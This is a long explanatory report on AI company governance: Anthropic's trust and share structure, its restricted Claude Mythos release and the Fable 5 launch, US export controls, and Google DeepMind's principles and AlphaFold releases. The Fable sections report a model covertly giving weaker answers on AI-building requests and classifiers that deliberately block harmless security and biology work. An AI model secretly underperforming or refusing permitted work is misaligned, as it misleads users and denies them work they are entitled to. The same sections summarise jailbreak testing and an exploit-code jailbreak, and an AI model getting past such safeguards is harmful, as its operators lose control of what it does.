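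The prospectus states on its first page that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance profit against other interests. It describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that Class A stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. It also says that safety tests may lead the company to delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use.

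These warnings inform buyers and also protect Anthropic. A stockholder who loses money because the company withheld a model will struggle to argue that she had no warning of that risk.

Still, a duty to balance the mission against profit does not require Anthropic to put the mission first. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds like a normal company. By his reading, Anthropic would slow the development of the most advanced models only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. That claim could justify many fast releases in the name of the mission, because a company that falls behind has less influence over how others build AI. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its commercial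 products.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Any such effect was hard to see in November, when the shares sold above Anthropic's proposed price range.

### A director the trust wants to remove

If the trustees lose confidence in a director who holds one of the trust's four seats, they can remove her even if the founders want to keep her. The founders can't use their 50.1% to block the removal, because the Class F share carries no vote on those seats.

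Replacing her may be harder. If her seat is the one that needs an additional approval, the trustees can't fill it alone, and the board would again be split three against three while it is empty. If the old tie-breaking rule survived the listing, removing her would give Dario Amodei the deciding vote. The trustees would do better to agree on a successor before they remove anyone.

The trustees can't remove Dario Amodei from the board, because the founders control the vote for his seat. But a company's board normally hires and fires the chief executive, so the trust's four directors could dismiss him from that job while he stayed on as a director.

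OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but staff and investors forced it to reverse the decision. Anthropic's founders and staff may have a formal way to overrule its trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can do so if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor, so a researcher who left for a rival laboratory in protest would lose her vote on the matter.

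This makes the employees important in any serious conflict. Without them, the founders can keep their own three seats but can't remove the trust's majority. Relying on employees as a check makes sense if they joined because they believe in the mission, but less so if their shares have made them rich, since they would then have the same reason as other investors to side with a popular chief executive.

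### A model that investors want sold

In the other kind of dispute, Anthropic finishes a model that could earn $10 billion a year but keeps it from general sale because the model is too good at breaking into computer systems, and investors want the revenue. Anthropic gave vetted users early access to Claude Mythos for similar reasons.

Even if every Class A holder outside the founders' group voted the same way, the Class F share would outvote them unless the founders were so divided that it followed the Class A votes. Even then, they would win only three of the seven board seats. Amazon and Google, which might lose the most, have no vote.

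Anthropic has also planned for investors who try to outlast its founders, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The trust's share does not expire, and once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. A hostile investor would then need years to replace even the directors whom stockholders elect.

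The listing made it easier for investors to sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Before it, they had to own 2% of Anthropic, worth $19.3 billion at the May valuation. Now they need only $2 million in shares, or about 24,000 shares at the listing price. But winning would be no easier, and a report from the company's own testers on the model's hacking ability would probably be enough for the directors to win.

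The remaining means of influence are persuasion and money. Shareholders can sell, and a falling price hurts employees who hold stock. A supplier that ties its funding to Anthropic's revenue can withhold money if the company misses a target. Financial pressure also affects the founders, who each held shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price, though they have pledged most of it to others. Only the trustees are supposed to be indifferent to the price. This is the best argument for having them, and it is also why it matters how involved they are in release decisions.

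### The trustees' part in a launch

The trustees seem to have no formal role in ordinary releases. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says the filing describes a team of testers who examine what each model could help cyberattackers do. Anthropic then decides case by case what to do with the model. A board committee helps oversee safety and security. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust.

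Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing the risks of powerful models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a written Risk Report is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy a model are acceptable. The trust has a direct vote in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on Anthropic's systems adding little marginal risk. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report.

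Marginal risk is a good case to single out. It is the argument most likely to let a company talk itself into a dangerous release, because each company can point to the others. But management writes the report and can avoid the trustees' vote by resting its case mainly on something else, such as the strength of its safeguards. The rule is also in a company policy rather than the certificate, so it is probably easier to change than the trust's right to elect directors.

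The certificate in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes the notice was meant to give the trust time to stop the transfer through its directors. Publishing a model's weights might count as a transfer, but a company that sells only a hosted service would rarely have to give such notice.

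Otherwise the trustees can affect a launch only through the people they appoint. They can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but a launch decision may take only days. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for leaving such decisions to the board. Sharma asks who would make sure that management gets the approvals before it goes ahead if management, the board and the trust disagree.

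### Whether stockholders can undo the trust

When Anthropic first described the trust, it acknowledged that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that nobody could assess the trust without those numbers, and that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach them. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported thresholds from the certificate itself, obtained from the State of Delaware. It treated the absence of anything worse as slightly good news, but said its concerns all still stood in some form.

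In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who helped design the trust defended the override as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against what the trustees might do. Five trustees who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions, and investors would be reluctant to invest billions of dollars if nobody could correct the trustees. The lawyers presented the trust as a modest experiment and said that the required supermajority would grow as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful.

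By September 2026 the certificate no longer contained a way for stockholders to override the trust. They could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and urged the company to release it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still called the trust opaque on 22 October. Four days later, after three years of criticism, Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus, apparently because it was preparing to sell shares.

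If Mowshowitz is right about the founders and employees, some way of overruling the trust survived. But the critics' original fear looks weaker now, because Amazon and Google hold stock that can't vote on general matters and so could not easily lead a stockholders' revolt against the trust. The people best placed to overrule it work at Anthropic. The company has also provided for the trust's share passing to someone who isn't bound by its mission. According to KSL, the directors would then still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, although those provisions leave them a lot of discretion.

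Outside investors who think the trustees are neglecting their duties have little recourse. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement in court, they need at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the votes of the trust and the founders' Class F share. They must have held that stake for a year and keep it until the case ends. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund own about a third of Anthropic in non-voting shares. If all the other shares can vote, 10% of them were worth roughly $100 billion at the listing price. A stockholder with $2 million in shares can sue over the directors' balancing, but only some of the world's largest investors could sue over the trust. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but their rights don't help an outside investor who disagrees with all three.

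### Who the trustees are

In October 2026 the trust had four members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a national security research group, the Center for a New American Security, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
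- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. He joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

According to the prospectus, the trustees are meant to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". These four trustees cover the last three fields well, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz therefore calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

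Anthropic could answer that the trustees choose directors and don't test models. Shah has had to judge which charities do the most good, and Bernanke ran an institution that had to resist short-term pressure from politicians and markets. Someone who has to dismiss a popular chief executive may need that kind of experience more than a background in machine learning. This answer is weaker for the Risk Reports that rest on marginal risk, because the trustees must judge a technical argument themselves and would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to identify its weaknesses.

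The trustees' independence is also open to question. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five financially disinterested members, and the company says the trust works to hold it to its mission. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

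Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees can reappoint them any number of times. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", so Amodei can serve on it. She can't veto an appointment, so the advance notice gives her only a small advantage, but it is odd in a structure meant to keep the trustees at a distance from the founders.

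The trust's fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Two months earlier, the OpenAI Foundation had given a seat to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Anthropic's trustees could answer much of the criticism of their expertise by making a similar appointment.

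## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. The company offered it only to about 50 organisations, which were to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a version for everyone, but within days the US government forced the company to withdraw it. The episode is the best test so far of what Anthropic's promise to develop AI "responsibly" means for a release decision.

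### A model for about 50 organisations

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are the large technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

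Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that developers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem;
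- a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic hadn't trained it for security work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its skill came from general training in coding and reasoning. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents exploit real flaws, the model scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

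Outsiders could inspect the three fixes, but they had to take the claim of "thousands" of flaws largely on trust. About 99% of the flaws were still unfixed in April, so Anthropic couldn't safely publish the details. It also had not reported how many had been validated. It published a cryptographic hash (a kind of fingerprint) for many of the flaws so that it could later prove what it had known in April.

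The DeepLearning.AI article compared the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and found "elements of a publicity stunt" in both. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison in *Claude Mythos*, because OpenAI had acted on a general fear of what fluent text might do, while Mythos would have given anyone with a credit card working attacks on most of the world's software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison also wrote that the restriction sounded necessary. The publicity was similar in both cases, but Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI did in 2019.

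Anthropic hoped to eventually let all its customers use Mythos-class models. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy required

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that this commitment implied a promise to pause, which the new version dropped.

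Anthropic reasoned that one company cannot keep the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore divided its old commitments into measures it would carry out regardless of what its rivals did and more demanding ones it would only recommend to the whole industry.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also point out that the old promise had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not take similar precautions. Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions.

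The version in force on 7 April was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1. It sets thresholds for four dangers:

1. helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
2. helping expert teams to make new ones;
3. sabotage by AI systems that have access to sensitive assets;
4. automating research in key fields, above all AI research itself.

None of these thresholds covers hacking. Earlier versions of the policy had no formal threshold for it either, only a note that Anthropic was assessing the capability, and the February rewrite removed that note. So the policy did not oblige Anthropic to withhold Mythos. In the system card, the long safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic attributes the decision to a "large increase in capabilities" and says the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements.

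Anthropic warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security, yet its main safety policy would have let it sell the model to anyone. The company would probably answer that the policy covers only the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and that it has other rules for lesser harms. Five days before the announcement, it had also clarified that it remained free to take precautions the policy did not require. Withholding Mythos was one such precaution, but because the choice was left to managers, they could also release the next dangerous model without breaking a rule.

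The policy did require Anthropic to publish an explanation of how a new model changes the risks whenever it publicly deploys one that is significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* accuses the company of failing to do this on time. By 7 April, many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". Whether Anthropic broke its policy depends on whether giving a model to a few chosen companies counts as public deployment.

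### Trustees, capacity and commercial interest

The policy gave Anthropic's trustees little part in the decision. Unless the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, managers only have to show them a Risk Report after approving it. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing doesn't mention the trustees. They may have encouraged the limited rollout in private, but the formal process did not require their advice, so that claim would need evidence from someone who was there.

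The trustees gained some influence on 29 April, when version 3.2 of the policy took effect. The trust can now ask for outside experts to review a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly (Anthropic, 2026). These powers could help the trustees question a later release, but they took effect three weeks too late to apply to Mythos Preview.

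A shortage of computing capacity is a more plausible explanation. When Anthropic released the public version in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, because it expected very high demand and wasn't sure it could meet that demand. It might have struggled even more to serve everyone in April. But a company short of capacity can charge more or limit each customer's use, and in June Anthropic told subscribers they would have to pay extra after the two weeks. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose customers who defend important software. It does mean that withholding the model cost Anthropic less, since it could not have earned much from customers it couldn't serve.

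Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict Mythos in April. The DeepLearning.AI article argued that as long as Mythos outperformed its competitors, Anthropic had little to lose by generating publicity while it prepared a commercial version. A wave of cyberattacks using Claude would also have been disastrous for a company about to go public. By June, a release was in its commercial interest. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before it put the new model on sale.

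Anthropic probably restricted the release for the reason it gave, which was that its managers thought the model was dangerous in the wrong hands. They made that decision when it required relatively little sacrifice. There is no known case yet of Anthropic withholding a model for a year while a rival sold something similar.

### One model with different safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic puts separate AI systems called classifiers between Fable and its users. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also screen for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says more than 95% of sessions never trigger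 a switch to Opus 4.8.

Glasswing partners, such as a bank's security team, get the model without the cybersecurity classifiers but with the biology and chemistry ones still on. Anthropic also planned to give biology researchers, such as those at a vaccine laboratory, access to the same model without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones still on.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests. For example, if a programmer asks Fable to check a payment page for security flaws, the classifier blocks the request because a thief might ask the same thing, even though she is probably protecting her own site. This also makes the system harder to trick, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only requests like hers, not more dangerous help. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, acknowledged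 to Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and would redirect some legitimate science and security work (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, requests worded to get around safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said that preventing them completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days.

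None of these safeguards would work if Anthropic released the model's weights. Anthropic described the joint launch as a step towards bringing advanced AI "to as many users as possible, as quickly and as safely as we can". Altman has said much the same about OpenAI's products, and both companies mean access to a service they control.

### The hidden limits

At launch, Anthropic also deliberately made Fable's answers worse when users asked for help building cutting-edge AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models. It did not tell users when this happened. Critics found the restriction in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

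Many AI researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried. He was right about Anthropic's own use, since the company had written in a risk report on Mythos Preview that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data.

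Anthropic backed down within about a day, apologising for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promising to show users every time the restriction applied. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer explanation, in which the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said a hidden one could be narrower and block fewer innocent requests, which let Anthropic launch sooner.

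That is a reasonable engineering argument, but it doesn't address what people were angry about. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend a week on a bad design or conclude that her idea doesn't work. Hidden limits also make every other answer less trustworthy, because she can't tell whether she is in the affected 0.03%.

The reversal changed only the secrecy, and Anthropic still sends requests about building advanced AI to a weaker model. Willison wanted it to stop restricting this category of requests altogether. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing programs. Anthropic could answer that Windows doesn't help anyone start an uncontrolled race in AI, but the rule would look the same if its purpose were to slow down competitors. OpenAI's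 silence about how it built GPT-4 raised the same problem.

### Nineteen days under export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

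The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) wrote that the order reportedly followed an Amazon report about a jailbreak, which made the White House worry about China's access. Hiru News mentioned concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia.

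Anthropic later gave its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

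This argument about marginal risk is a good one if the tests were fair, because blocking one model protects nobody when many other available models can do the same thing. However, Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government did not set out its own evidence in the order. The government may also have worried less about this jailbreak than about what the next one would allow.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

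The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, in a letter seen by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. According to The Decoder, their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline.

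In those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary coding work. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that some users complained in July that Fable now refused basic questions about biology.

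Anthropic had other reasons to settle besides the jailbreak. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Bove notes that investors would hesitate to buy shares in a company whose products the government could turn off at will.

On 12 June, officials used export law to overrule Anthropic's decision that Fable was safe enough to sell. They did so in an afternoon, without the vetting framework that the federal government introduced in August. Nothing in Anthropic's certificate, trust or safety policy affected the outcome.

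### From invitation to application

At first, companies could get Mythos only if Anthropic invited them. By early June, about 200 firms had access, after Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. In April, Anthropic had promised a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions. On 6 October, it opened an expanded version of the program with three levels of access and moved Glasswing members to one called Specialized Access.

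Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Vetted security teams can apply for it through that programme, and biologists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. A small security firm that has the model read 40 million tokens of code and write 4 million tokens of reports would pay $480, compared with $1,500 for Mythos Preview. The vetting is now probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

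By then, Mythos was no longer Anthropic's most capable model in areas the company considered dangerous. Without its safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack skills, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Opus also did better at rediscovering known software flaws and at designing proteins. Anthropic could offer Opus to ordinary customers because it relied on the classifiers to block dangerous requests. It now vets people mainly to decide who may use a model with fewer classifiers.

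### Whom the restriction served

Anthropic chose the first partners itself. Several of the outside companies that launched Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, already owned Anthropic stock or bought some in November. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks used the best tool in their field before most of their competitors. Smaller firms might reasonably think that vetted access favours large ones.

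A good argument for the list is that these companies make or protect software that billions of people use, so a fix from Microsoft protects far more people than one from a small firm. Every extra partner also adds employees who might leak or misuse access to the model. If the aim was to fix the most important flaws quickly and quietly, Anthropic had to start with large organisations.

That defence is weaker for open source software, which volunteers often maintain with little money. Anthropic included the Linux Foundation and let maintainers apply for access. It also donated $2.5 million to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. But finding a flaw now takes much less work than fixing it. A volunteer who receives fifty reports from a model still has to check each one, write the repair and make sure it breaks nothing else, and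 credits for finding more flaws don't help with that work.

The public benefit therefore depends on how many flaws people fixed. Anthropic's staff had found the three flaws it described in April. The company promised to report within 90 days on the project's lessons and fixes, as far as it could disclose them. When it launched Fable in June, it said the models had helped defenders secure critically important software, but gave no figures.

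Scientists objected that Anthropic withheld some of Fable's abilities from them because of what others might do. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the restrictions by imagining Claude telling a cancer researcher that it couldn't help. He thought concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows science and harms humanity. Anthropic had said it wanted to narrow the biology safeguards as soon as possible. Its planned programme for biologists would at first admit only a small number.

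Partners outside the United States learned in June that their access depended on the US government as well as Anthropic. The first approval covered only American organisations, and when Fable returned to the public worldwide, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos access for its foreign partners. A hospital network in Europe could have met every condition Anthropic set and still suddenly lost the model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* suggests that the foreign partners' countries now have a strong reason to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers.

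The restriction could give defenders only a limited amount of time. Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. Less than five months later, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws.

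## Google DeepMind: a public-benefit mission inside an ordinary corporation

Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which is close to the purpose in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. But Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, and no charity, trust or public benefit clause backs the mission, so nobody can sue Alphabet's directors for neglecting it. If the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter, those companies should sometimes make decisions that Google would not.

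### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. The price was more than $500 million, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The founders wanted limits on what Google could do with their work, and Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance.

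The public learned of the board only through a leak. The Guardian asked about it repeatedly over the following years, but DeepMind would not reveal who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met.

A private contract apparently gave the board real power. 9to5Google, relaying an investigation by the magazine *1843*, reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

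If that description is right, few AI companies have given so much power to a body responsible for their mission. But the board would control AGI only once DeepMind had built it, and Google would have had a strong incentive to dispute that DeepMind had done so. That power also gave the board no say over the ordinary models that DeepMind would release in the meantime. The public could not read the contract or enforce it.

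DeepMind's managers evidently wanted more protection, because they spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, Singh reported.

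Google had a financial reason to refuse. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and The Verge Today concluded that Google could not grant it anything like nonprofit status and still get its money's worth. DeepMind's founders also had little bargaining power, because they had already sold their company when they asked for independence. Almost the only threat they could make was that they and their researchers might leave. OpenAI's charity, by contrast, controlled the business before investors arrived, so the investors had to accept its terms, at least on paper. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

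### The principles Google rewrote

Google made its best-known public promises about AI in response to staff protests. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. That June the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles for the whole company, including a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google removed the list on 4 February 2025.

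| Google's promise in 2018 | What replaced it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| No technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| No weapons, or other technology meant mainly to injure people | Nothing specific |
| No technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing specific |
| No technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | The oversight should align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

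*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed the deletion from screenshots of the old page, and the Jersey Evening Post (2025) quoted the new wording.

Google replaced a list of things it would not do with a description of how it would make decisions. Anyone could check the old promise on weapons against what Google sold. Showing that Google's oversight is not "appropriate" is much harder, because Google decides what is appropriate. In a letter published by his office, Senator Markey made a similar complaint about the "vague language" in Google's announcement.

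Hassabis, who had asked for a ban on military use in 2014, explained the change with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, as TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) reported. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Fortune (2025) noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

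The executives' argument has some merit. A person can sincerely come to believe that democratic governments need better AI than their enemies have, and the old list never ruled out all military work. In 2022 Google was one of four companies that won a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. But the argument is at least as good a reason to work with democratic militaries under stated limits as it is to remove the limits. It also does not explain why Google dropped its promise about surveillance that violates international norms.

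The 2018 principles seem to have affected at least one release decision. That December, Google announced that its cloud business would not offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions, although Amazon was already selling such a service. A promise without legal force can therefore constrain a company, but only as long as its managers and staff believe in it. Google later deleted the list, as the imaginary Larkfield board could have deleted its line about sharing models, and critics could do little more than object.

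### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Determining one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain, usually well enough for biologists to use.

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in July 2021, with the weights and the code for running it. Together with the European Bioinformatics Institute, it also put the model's predictions in a free database, which covered more than 200 million proteins a year later. At first only non-commercial users could use the weights, but DeepMind lifted that restriction early in 2022. It did not publish the training code, so AlphaFold 2 was not fully open, but a small biotechnology firm could then run it without paying or asking permission.

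In February 2024, Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* listed AlphaFold and Android among the company's open-source projects. Eleven weeks later, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code or weights.

The new version could also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs, which made it far more valuable commercially. DeepMind had developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet set up in 2021. In January 2024 Isomorphic had signed deals with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis that could bring it nearly $3 billion. Outside scientists got a detailed description of the method and a website where they could make ten predictions a day, for non-commercial work only. The website did not let them test new drug molecules of their own.

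More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter to *Nature* protesting that other researchers could not properly check or build on the work without the code. One of the organisers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and asked for the code but not received it. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, and its editors had to explain publicly why they had made an exception.

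Within days DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. The code came with a non-commercial licence. Researchers had to apply to DeepMind for the weights, and DeepMind could refuse. Those who received the weights could not share them or use the model's predictions to train a competing model. This form of restricted access is unusual because approved users receive their own copy of the model.

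DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts about the risks of AlphaFold 3, including biosecurity. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific work, told *Nature* that the company also had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. This commercial reason explains the restrictions better than biosecurity does, because the licence excluded drug companies but let universities apply, and a drug company is no more likely than a university to build a biological weapon.

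DeepMind could reply that new medicines benefit humanity too, and that Isomorphic would struggle to pay for developing them if every rival had the same tool. That may be true, but if so, the mission could justify either publishing AlphaFold 3 or keeping it for Isomorphic, so it can't have settled the question. DeepMind changed its decision because of pressure from scientists, whose good opinion its researchers need, and the norms of a journal they want to publish in.

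The restrictions soon protected less than DeepMind had hoped, because in November 2024 researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies could use freely. As with GPT-2, outsiders with a description of the method built something comparable within months.

### Gemma's changing licence

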